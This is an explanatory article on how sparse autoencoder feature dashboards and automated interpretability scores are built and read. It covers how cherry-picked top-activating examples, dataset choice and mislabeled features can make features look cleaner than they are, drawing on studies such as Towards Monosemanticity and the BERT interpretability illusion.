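# Cherry-picked feature examples and the reliability of automated interpretability scores

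## What are feature dashboards and automated interpretability scores?

A feature dashboard is a web page about one internal unit of a language model. It shows the texts on which the unit is most active, how often it is active, and which words it makes the model more likely to produce next. An automated interpretability score is a number that rates a short written description of such a unit. One language model writes the description from examples, another uses it to predict where the unit will be active, and the score measures how well those predictions match the unit's actual activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies neural networks by examining their parts, rely on both when they say that some part of a model "means" San Francisco or Arabic script.

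### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. "San" with a space in front and "San" without one are different tokens. At each layer, the model computes long lists of numbers for every token. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these numbers, called its activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to the token given the text before it. In the simplest designs, negative values become zero, so a neuron is either off or on to some degree.

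Many neurons in a network stand for more than one thing, so a researcher can't read the network by listing its neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The overlaps do little harm as long as few of the concepts occur together. In the same model, Bricken and colleagues searched each neuron's twenty strongest examples for Arabic script and found only one Arabic text. The model still tracked Arabic script, through a pattern in which 27 neurons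 have appreciable weight.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that learns such patterns. It takes the list of activations x that the model produces for a token and rebuilds it from a few entries of a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, a fixed pattern across the neurons. The number fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive, measures how much of that pattern is present, and b is a constant. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises the sum of the fᵢ, so nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Suppose only f₃(x) = 2.0 and f₁₇(x) = 0.5 are nonzero. Then x ≈ b + 2.0 d₃ + 0.5 d₁₇, and anyone who knows what those two directions stand for can describe the model's state at that token. A direction together with its activation fᵢ(x) is called a feature, or in some papers a latent.

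Training does not label features, so each one has only a number. Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons in the run they studied most closely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Spending one minute on each of the others would still take a person more than twenty years without breaks.

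### Reading a dashboard

Anyone can browse these features on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that Johnny Lin created. Its dashboards follow a design that Anthropic published in 2023. A fairly ordinary example is feature 2543 in a dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

Neuronpedia's page for this feature shows three labels at the top, each from a different language model: "references to the city of San Francisco", "'San' followed by a name", and "names starting with San". A reader could test the first label against the other two with a text that mentions San Diego. If the San Francisco label is right, the feature should be off there.

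A dashboard mainly shows top-activating examples, which are short excerpts with colour on the tokens where the feature is active. For the best-known feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues print five excerpts from the twenty texts that activate it most strongly, and all five name the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's earlier dashboards also divide the range between zero and the maximum activation into activation intervals and give examples from each. In the weaker intervals of the Golden Gate feature, Templeton and colleagues found other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

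A histogram shows how many tokens fall at each activation strength, and the feature's density, the share of all tokens on which it is active, appears next to it. Bricken and colleagues coloured the histogram of their Arabic-script feature by whether each token was Arabic. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The Arabic share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at activations above 5.

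Feature 2543 has a density of 0.062%, which is the share of tokens it is active on. Neuronpedia's dashboard draws on 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, so the feature is active on about 2,900 of them. A reader who looks at the top twenty excerpts sees a small part of those activations.

The last panel estimates how the feature affects the model's output. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's final matrix estimates how much the feature raises or lowers each candidate's logit. For feature 2543, the top of the list is "San" in several spellings, at up to 0.63, with "Diego" at 0.53 and "Francisco" at 0.52. This fits the two broader labels better than the San Francisco one. But the same top ten includes "ChildScrollView", which comes from program code, at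 0.56, and the Dutch word "Geplaatst". At the other end, the German "Verfahrens" scores −0.63, equal in size to the top score. According to *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, a post on how to read this panel, such negative entries are often uninterpretable.

Other features have a much cleaner output panel. For one feature from the larger Gemma 2 9B, also on Neuronpedia, the ten most promoted tokens are all forms of "dashboard" or "dash", with weights up to 2.17.

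These weights are approximate, and a feature may raise a token's score in places where the model would never choose it. Ablation is the more direct test. The researcher sets the feature to zero, runs the rest of the model and records how its predictions change. When Bricken and colleagues did this to the Arabic-script feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

### Three choices behind any display

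Researchers choose which features to show. Bricken and colleagues devote their detailed case studies to four of 4,096 features, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Templeton and colleagues also chose features with straightforward interpretations for their opening examples, and they state that these are not meant to represent the whole dictionary.

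Dashboards usually show the examples that activate a feature most strongly. They can also show a sample spread evenly over the activation intervals, or a random sample of all activations. Weak activations will dominate the random sample if they are the most common. The same feature can appear to represent something different depending on which method is used.

The text from which examples are drawn gets less attention, though it can determine whether a feature appears to do anything at all. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B over ten million tokens from a public text collection, in stretches of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never activated. The figure was 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and 1% with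 short stretches from the Pile, a collection closer to the dictionaries' training text.

The features themselves also reflect the quirks of the text collection. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that is active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. It fires on 0.02% of all tokens because the Pile contains so many scientific papers. A dashboard built from a collection of novels would show almost no examples of it.

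Cherry-picking, the selection of cases that suit a claim, can happen at any of these points. It need not be dishonest, and researchers sometimes disclose it. Bricken and colleagues write that the features in their case studies are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". They explain that a computer can recognise Arabic script by its characters, whereas no simple rule identifies text about fantasy games.

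Cherry-picking can also be unconscious. A researcher who scrolls through hundreds of dashboards will remember the ones that made sense. Bricken and colleagues mention features that made no sense to them until they inspected them more deeply. That is good research practice, but a reader who sees only the final interpretation cannot tell how many other features were examined as closely, or how many interpretations failed before one fit.

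Selection can also be built into a default setting, where nobody notices it as a choice. Under *np_max-act-logits*, one of Neuronpedia's methods for producing labels, the labelling model receives the 24 tokens around a feature's maximum activation and the top ten logits. The software selects the strongest examples this way for every feature, without anyone picking flattering ones by hand. Lin and Bloom (2024), in *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, warned that maximum activating examples can mislead, so they gave users a box for testing a feature on their own text.

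### The automated alternative

Reading examples by hand is slow as well as selective. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author scored samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, and the team called the work labor intensive. To score larger numbers of them, the team used a procedure that OpenAI researchers had devised for neurons, in which language models have two roles.

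The explainer reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description, called an explanation, of what makes the feature activate. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active in phrases such as "will return to", "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". Their explainer's explanation begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". The scorer then receives the explanation and a set of texts, without their true activations, and predicts where the feature is active. The automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the true activations. Versions of the score differ in what the scorer predicts (a strength for each token, or a yes or no for a whole passage) and in how they measure agreement.

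Automated scoring has an advantage over a page of examples because it can show that an explanation is wrong. An explanation may fit the texts it was written from but fail to predict the feature's activity on other texts, which lowers its score. Explanations are also cheap to generate. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 for a million features, so researchers can sample features at random instead of choosing them.

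However, whoever builds the pipeline still makes the same three choices: which features enter it, which examples the explainer reads and which texts the scorer judges. These choices are harder to see in a single score than on a dashboard, where a reader can at least look at the excerpts.

Public labels are the most visible product of this process. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the platform, explains that GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 wrote the labels for many features after seeing their top activations, and that some labels also have a score of up to 100. Labels without a score have not been tested in this way. One feature of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a density of 0.000%, and its label on Neuronpedia is the explainer's own remark that "neuron 4 did not activate for any tokens in the provided examples". Any reader can see that this label failed, but a fluent, wrong label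 is much harder to spot, and a score is the main automatic way to catch it. Paulo and colleagues argue that because scoring is cheap, one can simply use scores to filter out bad explanations.

Researchers also use these scores to judge which SAEs are good. No one has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so designers compare SAEs on indirect measures. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight such measures, including an automated interpretability score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which studies whether more interpretable SAEs are more useful, uses that score as its definition of interpretability.

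*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls SAEBench the de facto standard and describes how SAE research depends on it. Most progress on SAEs comes from small changes, such as a different penalty or activation function. Researchers use SAEBench's measures to justify each change, and later work builds on whichever version scored best. If a measure ranks SAEs badly, researchers put effort into changes that only look like improvements and overlook real ones.

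Researchers also use labels in everyday work to find and choose features. Neuronpedia lets users search over 50 million features and other directions by comparing their words with each explanation, so users may never find a feature they need if its label is wrong. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an introduction by researchers at Google, describes steering as the usual next step. The user picks a feature by its label, raises its activation and watches the model's output shift toward the concept. A user who does this with feature 2543 because it is labeled San Francisco may well get output about San Diego instead.

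## Why can a feature's strongest examples mislead?

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) tried to find out what single neurons in BERT mean. BERT is a language model from 2018 that reads a sentence and produces, among other things, a list of 768 numbers that researchers use to represent the whole sentence. The team treated each number as a neuron and looked at the sentences that activated it most strongly. Many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on the first dataset, but many of those meanings disappeared on a second one.

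### One neuron, three meanings

The paper's main example is neuron 221, whose strongest examples change with the text searched, even though the model stays the same. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activate it most strongly ask what a song by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash, or Tears for Fears means. Among 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the strongest ones open with a date and report an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber or the band Queen signing a new contract. In the strongest sentences from novels, somebody takes an object out of something, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Most people who saw only the Quora examples would label the neuron "questions about song meanings", which doesn't describe the other two sets.

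To see how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a random sample of Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences in four datasets. They then put together sets containing the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random.

A random direction works like this. If x is the list of 768 numbers for a sentence and v is a direction, the sentence's activation along v is

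⟨x, v⟩ = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x₇₆₈v₇₆₈

For neuron 221, v has a 1 in position 221 and zeros everywhere else, so the sum is just x₂₂₁. A random direction has a random number in every position, so it mixes every neuron in arbitrary proportions.

Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern that at least three sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or sentence length. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

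| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Annotators found patterns in the top sentences far more often than in random draws, and agreed about them more, so the patterns were mostly real. But they varied between datasets, and a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four.

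The table's second row gives the strongest reason to doubt top examples. Random directions, which were not trained to do anything, had a theme among their top sentences as often as neurons did, and about as many of the sentences fitted it. A coherent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents the theme, because a randomly chosen direction would probably produce an equally coherent set.

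These numbers come from a few dozen sets and the neurons of one model. Sparse autoencoders learn their directions, so their features could well be more meaningful than random directions. But the BERT result is a reason to doubt that top examples alone could show this.

### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each dataset is a narrow and unusual sample of English. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from the 768 numbers, so the datasets occupy different regions of the space. The Quora question furthest along a direction may therefore lie far from the novel's sentence furthest along it, and the two need not be about the same thing.

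That explains why the themes differ between datasets. There are themes at all because of a second cause: BERT places similar sentences close together. If two sentences have nearly equal lists x and x′, their activations along any direction v differ by ⟨x − x′, v⟩, which is small. So the sentences most similar to the top one along a direction tend to rank high too, which makes the top ten look as if they share a concept.

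They tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours in the whole space. If the top ten sentences form a single neighbourhood, the two sets of distances should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically significant over all the data (p = 0.0004), but not in two of the four datasets taken alone. Both overlaps are small, so clustering may be only part of the explanation.

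The third cause is the annotators. Six people looked for patterns, and their individual averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction, so some of the patterns probably depend more on who read the sentences than on the sentences themselves.

The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest, and again when they removed 10%, so a handful of odd sentences do not seem to have produced the whole effect. Such sentences did appear often among the strongest examples. The most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten 56 times.

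"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" did find some directions whose meaning is stable across four datasets. The study divided each neuron's activation range into fifths and counted how often common words occurred in each. In any single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall across the fifths, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four datasets, though this is still far more than chance would produce. Because a pattern found in one dataset usually doesn't carry over to the other three, the paper recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets.

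### Below the top of the range

A label based on a feature's strongest examples can also fail on the same body of text, if the feature's weaker activations have little to do with its strongest ones. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proved, for image networks, that knowing which inputs make a unit most and least active does not in general let anyone predict its response to other inputs, or even whether that response is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Only strong prior knowledge about the unit removes the problem. The proof concerns what can be guaranteed, and real units may be more predictable than the worst case.

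Strong examples can mislead even for a fairly reliable feature, such as the Arabic-script feature in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Nearly all of its strong activations fall on Arabic text, but only 25% of its weakest ones do, so a reader who took every weak activation to mean "Arabic script" would be wrong three times out of four. A weak activation is still good evidence of Arabic, because 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic in the training text.

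Bricken and colleagues suggest that such a decline may mean the features are "not quite right". If the learned direction lies at a slight angle to the one they wanted to find, other concepts can activate it weakly. They also admit that some polysemanticity may be hidden in low activations, which the top examples would not reveal. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, a 2025 study, describes a similar pattern in which different concepts activate the same neuron in distinct ranges.

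Bricken and colleagues thought their earlier work had paid too much attention to the strongest examples, since many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to have only one meaning when judged by those examples alone. They therefore drew examples from 11 evenly spaced activation intervals for their blinded ratings of random features. Examples from the higher intervals fitted the interpretations better than those from the lower ones.

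Dividing a feature's activation range into evenly spaced intervals can leave little room for its most common activations. Suppose that a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with activations up to 10, and that 900 of them are below 1. Ten evenly spaced intervals would give those 900 tokens one panel out of ten, while deciles, which split the tokens into ten groups of equal size, would give them nine. Both displays are accurate, but they would give a reader very different ideas of what the feature usually does.

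### How much do weak activations matter?

One of Robert AIZI's (2024) complaints about Anthropic's feature browser for Claude 3 Sonnet, in the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, was that a feature's strongest examples can mislead. Templeton and colleagues had asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature on a scale from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored very well and weak ones scored worse. Reading the published graph by eye, AIZI estimated that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations, and that the bridge is irrelevant to the median text where the feature is active. These are rough estimates for one feature. AIZI asked for the browser to show, next to each interval of activation strength, the share of activations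 that falls in it.

Templeton and colleagues do not expect very weak activations to mean much. They found that rounding small activations down to zero can make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They also say that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, so it is most important for the label to be correct for those activations.

Bricken and colleagues also make that last argument, and it is strong for their one-layer model. There, a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step, so an activation of 8 has about sixteen times the effect of an activation of 0.5. They concede that they have only heuristic arguments for larger models, and Claude 3 Sonnet is much larger. Even if each weak activation has a small effect, there may be so many of them that their combined effect is large.

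A commenter under AIZI's post proposed a way to take both facts into account, which is to weight each activation by its strength:

weighted share = (sum of activations that fit the label) / (sum of all activations)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on each of 10 tokens that fit its label and 0.5 on each of 90 that don't. The label fits only 10% of the tokens, but those tokens account for 80 / (80 + 45), or 64%, of the total activation. Bricken and colleagues made a plot weighted by activation for the Arabic-script feature, and most of the total activation came from Arabic text. One commenter thought that the weak activations still matter, because the model may be using them in other computations that nobody has interpreted.

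The right number depends on what the label is for. AIZI accepts that a feature can be useful for steering even if only its strongest activations fit the label, since the researcher sets the activation very high anyway. Templeton and colleagues describe a "code error" feature that fires on misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid input in several programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. AIZI imagines using this feature as an alarm instead, shutting a model down whenever the feature fires too much, and objects that it also fires on many things that are not errors. Raising the threshold would remove some of the false alarms, but the system would then miss errors that activate the feature only weakly.

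AIZI gives no count of false alarms for this feature, so the objection assumes that it resembles the Golden Gate one. But the tests that Templeton and colleagues describe don't settle the question either. They mostly show that the feature responds to errors, and a reliable error detector must also stay inactive on correct code, which is far more common.

The choice of examples also affects the explanations that language models write. Paulo and colleagues had a model explain more than 500 features, either from their top examples or from examples across the whole range of activation strengths. The explanations based only on top examples were more concise and better at ruling out texts on which the feature is inactive, but they missed more of the weaker activations and scored lower on average.

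In one case, the explainer was given only a feature's top examples and described "the concept of a buffer". When given examples from the whole range, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the share of passages that the scorer classified correctly rose from 74% to 93%. But a wider sample can also make the explanation worse. For another feature, the top examples led to an explanation about food and leftovers that was 89% accurate, while the wider sample led to a vague one about prepositions, articles and words for possession that was 54% accurate, hardly better than guessing.

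### Trying labels on new text

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, directly tested labels written by a language model. They wrote new sentences and checked which features became active. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with public dictionaries of about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers.

The first feature examined, in layer 18, largely fit its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on "coffee" and "espresso" in an English passage and on the corresponding words in German and Japanese, though it missed some terms, such as "portafilter" and "crema". Across sentences written at four levels of relevance to coffee, its activation rose with each level. Steering with the feature changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

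A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" turned out to respond to the token "coff", including the one in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote about a coffin, but when they suppressed the feature it used words such as "casket", as one would expect if the feature responds to the letters rather than the drink. A feature labeled "Morocco" was also active on "morsel" and "morals", and one labeled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was active on the exposure setting of a camera.

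The coffin case shows how a wrong label can fit a feature's top examples. In most text collections, "coff" is probably the start of "coffee" far more often than of "coffin", so the strongest examples could look the same whether the feature responds to coffee or to the letters "coff". To tell the two apart, someone has to think of testing the feature on "coffin".

A feature's strongest examples can also hide its dependence on context. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive when the word "coffee" stood alone. It was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison.

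Ronge and colleagues also asked whether labels can tell similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee, so they wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label and measured all five features on every list. If the labels captured the differences, each feature should have been the most active on its own list, but only two of the five were.

One feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Other features reached their maximum only on the marker that opens every text. For example, a feature for "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques" had an activation of 100.5 on that marker. The strongest example of such a feature contains no information about its label, although Ronge and colleagues could often still use the feature to steer the model in the direction the label suggests.

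They present all of these as illustrations, not as a representative sample, so their study doesn't show how common bad labels are. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find are cause for concern in safety-critical uses. They also leave open whether the "exposure" feature combines several human concepts or has a single meaning that the labelling model described badly.

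## Are the features shown in papers typical?

A well-documented feature shows that a dictionary contains at least one feature of that kind, but not how common such features are. Bricken and colleagues call their case studies of Arabic script, DNA, Hebrew and base64 an "existence proof", and use a separate analysis to test whether the typical feature is interpretable.

The existence claim was worth proving in 2023, when people could reasonably doubt that a dictionary would find clear meanings that no single neuron already had. For each of the four features, the team tried to show that it is active almost only in its context, is active on most of that context, and changes the model's output in a way that fits the context. They also checked that no neuron duplicated the feature and that a similar feature appeared in a second model trained from a different random start.

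Testing the first two points requires an independent way to recognise the context, so Bricken and colleagues wrote formulas that estimate from the characters alone whether a text is, for example, Arabic. The correlation between formula and feature was 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. They attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the formula, which also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a separate feature.

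Hand-picking made stricter tests possible here. The price is that features a formula can recognise may well be clearer than the rest.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a dictionary has 10,000 features and that 5% of them are clean, in that each has one clear meaning. That makes 500 clean features, so a paper can easily show 20 of them. A random sample of 20 features would contain one clean feature on average, and about 36% of such samples would contain none (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The chance that all 20 would be clean is less than one in 10²⁶.

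If one feature in 20 were clean, finding 20 clean ones by hand would mean looking at about 400 dashboards, which would take less than seven hours at a minute each. Larger dictionaries make it even easier to fill a paper with clean examples. The largest one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* has about 12 million features that ever activate, so if only one in a thousand were clean, there would still be 12,000 to choose from.

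Twenty cherry-picked features look the same whether 5% or 95% of the features in the dictionary are clean. Even a small random sample can distinguish these cases. If 15 of 20 randomly chosen features are clean, then probably between 51% and 91% of the whole dictionary is clean.

The share also depends on what counts as clean. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, lists five criteria that researchers use for a unit with a single meaning:

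- it is active on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a concept;
- it has a short description;
- it plays one causal role;
- it cannot be split into smaller parts.

A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another, as even the showcase features in *Towards Monosemanticity* do. The Arabic-script feature is coherent, but in five of the random examples it was inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different feature was active. A dictionary of 512 features has one feature for base64, while the dictionary of 4,096 has three, which respond mainly to letters, digits, and strings that encode ordinary text, respectively.

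### A blinded rating of random features

To find out about the typical feature, Bricken and colleagues used a blinded rating of random features and neurons by one of the authors, Adam Jermyn. Jermyn formed an interpretation of each unit from its examples and the tokens it promotes, then gave points as follows:

| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
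| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, whether their effects differ clearly in size from those that do | 0 or 1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the extra point is only available when the promoted tokens fit imperfectly. Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron got 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval got 12. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they describe this threshold as very subjective.

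Blinding stops a rater from favouring features over neurons, even unconsciously. A generous rater would be generous to both, and a gap between 0 and 12 is hard to explain as noise, so the comparison is fairly convincing. Someone who knows the dashboards well might still recognise a feature from the shape of its histogram, which would weaken the blinding.

The absolute score is less certain. Jermyn helped write the rubric and was the only rater, so it is unclear how much the scores depend on who assigns them. In the BERT study, the annotators' averages differed by almost a factor of three. The 412 scores are also not independent, because each unit was scored on about 2.5 intervals on average, all with the same interpretation. The threshold is rather lenient too, since an interpretation can get 9 points with full marks for confidence and activating tokens, one point for specificity and none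 for the promoted tokens.

The team's results for the typical feature also exclude 460 of the 4,096 features, or 11% of the dictionary. Of these, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and 292 were active on less than one in a million. The team says that almost none of the extremely rare features in the second group are interpretable. Including both groups would not move the median much. But in a replication printed with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found that more than half of the features belonged to a very rare group, although a significant fraction of all features were interpretable. Whether the typical feature in a dictionary like that is interpretable depends on whether the rare ones are included.

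### A joke about random selection

*A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features* (McDougall, 2024), an April Fools' Day post, makes fun of how researchers present features. It offers a "small sample", supposedly chosen independently of the researcher, in which every feature is spectacular. One fires on events that *The Simpsons* predicted. Another appears to fire on DNA, but two rounds of longer excerpts show that it is specific to Japanese variants of the brown rat. A third makes no sense until someone assigns a Morse symbol to each of its four activation levels, and then its strongest examples repeatedly spell "let me out of the box".

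The post's main criticism is in its title, which describes the features as both "random" and a "selection". The rat and the Morse code illustrate a different point, that a researcher who can keep changing the display will eventually find a pattern. McDougall also mocks the way people explain away exceptions. One top example for the *Simpsons* feature is first contact with aliens in 2025, which the show never predicted. Instead of counting this against his explanation of the feature, he promises to watch the news.

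Random sampling keeps researchers from cherry-picking features, but they can still try ten interpretations of each feature until one fits. Scoring interpretations with a fixed rubric helps, especially if the rubric covers weak activations as well as strong ones. However, Jermyn formed each interpretation from the same kind of evidence that was then used to score it.

McDougall, who wrote the joke post, works in the field and co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which appeared seven weeks later. The post ends by recommending a tutorial to anyone who wants to do real SAE research.

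### Searching for features on purpose

Templeton and colleagues explain how they found the features they display. They had too many to inspect, so they searched for the ones they wanted, mainly by giving the model a prompt about a topic and listing the features that were most active on it. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the list begins with the Golden Gate feature, followed by one for the word "bridge" in several languages.

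The most active features often reflect only punctuation or grammar. In those cases, the team used several prompts, kept the features that were active on all of them, and dropped those that were also active on contrasting prompts. Claude sometimes wrote the prompts, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. The team also looked at features with similar directions, and ranked features by their estimated effect on the model's choice between two next tokens. To find a feature related to unsafe code, they trained a simple classifier on secure and vulnerable programs. Automatic labels made all of these searches much easier, so a feature with a poor label was probably less likely to end up in the paper.

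Searching by topic is a sensible way to find a feature for deception or bioweapons, but it can't show what share of the dictionary concerns such things. The search method can also affect how the results look. In one experiment, researchers asked a model questions about itself and removed every feature that was also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. Because the filter is designed to remove the ordinary features of a conversation, the list looks more dramatic than the full set of active features would.

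Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of a feature. For example, the model may use a feature for emotions when it tells someone that it has no emotions. They say that the existence of safety-related features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, because knowing about lies differs from being able to lie, and both differ from actually lying. They think that studying when these features activate is more informative. They also say that their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

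Templeton and colleagues also describe their example of multi-step reasoning as "somewhat cherry-picked". The model has to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features with the largest effect on its answer, Sacramento, include ones for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, California and capitals. For some other prompts, the same method mostly found features tied to the wording of the prompt or the answer, with no interesting intermediate steps. This disclosure makes the example much easier to judge, but Templeton and colleagues don't report how many prompts failed.

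Without such counts, readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a list of features. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, AIZI took 22 safety-related features listed for the one-million-feature dictionary and looked for counterparts in the list for the 34-million-feature dictionary. Only 7 had one, and AIZI concluded that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. A commenter objected that the lists were not exhaustive and bet, with 80% confidence, that a search of the larger dictionary would find at least some of the missing features. This is a good objection, because both lists came from targeted searches, and a feature's absence may only mean that nobody looked for it or that it was left off the list.

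One analysis in *Scaling Monosemanticity* avoids cherry-picking by starting from a fixed list of concepts. The team gave the model the name of each London borough, took the five most active features, and had a person judge whether any of the features' automatically generated explanations specifically indicated that borough. The largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs, although the model could name all of them. This result is more informative than a single example, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because it includes the failures.

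To assess typical features, Templeton and colleagues also used random samples. They examined 50 features and 50 neurons by hand and found the neurons much less interpretable, since most of them responded to several unrelated contexts. An automated comparison of 100 features with 100 neurons also found the features more interpretable. These results support the claim that features are clearer than neurons more strongly than the claim that most features are clear, because a feature can be clearer than an uninterpretable neuron and still be hard to interpret.

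### Later evidence

Ronge and colleagues examined whether their coffee feature, which fit its label, was typical. They found other features that fit their labels, including one for regret and mourning, one for phrases such as "would have", and one for lists. When they turned up the regret feature, the model continued a cheerful opening about summer sorrowfully. They also found many features for which neither the activations nor the effects of steering matched the label.

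These failures are hand-picked too. The 32 dictionaries contain about a million features in total, so anyone looking for good or bad examples will find them. A single bad label shows that not every label can be trusted, but it doesn't show that most labels are wrong.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers evaluate SAEs, but it doesn't count how often papers pick the features they show and how often they draw them at random. It covers which example texts the explainer sees, which is a separate choice from which features a paper shows. Its proposed checklist for papers that report automated scores also has no entry for how the displayed features were chosen.

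Their own experiments show that even a random sample of features is filtered by how often the features activate. They wanted about 250 active features per experiment. Drawing 300 candidates was enough for Pythia-160M, a small open model, but they drew 2,000 for the larger Apertus-8B. Most of those 2,000 probably activate too rarely to show up in an evaluation text of only about 320,000 tokens. Requiring ten activating examples per feature removed another 51% of the Apertus features. An average score from such a pipeline covers only features that activate fairly often, and rarer ones may be harder or easier to explain.

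Showing the highest-scoring features would not make the examples typical, because they would still be selected. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the top ten features on one random draw of examples barely overlap with the top ten on another.

### Why researchers stopped rating by hand

Labeling every feature requires automation because, as Paulo and colleagues point out, there are so many of them. The number of features matters less for judging what is typical, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the sample's size. A hundred random features are enough to estimate the share of clean features to within about ten percentage points, whether the dictionary has ten thousand features or ten million.

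Human rating becomes laborious when researchers use it to compare SAEs. Suppose 50% of the features are clean in one SAE and 60% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to rate about 390 features from each. That is 780 ratings for a single comparison, almost five times the number of units that Jermyn rated. A benchmark with 200 SAEs would need 78,000 ratings, and each new design would add more.

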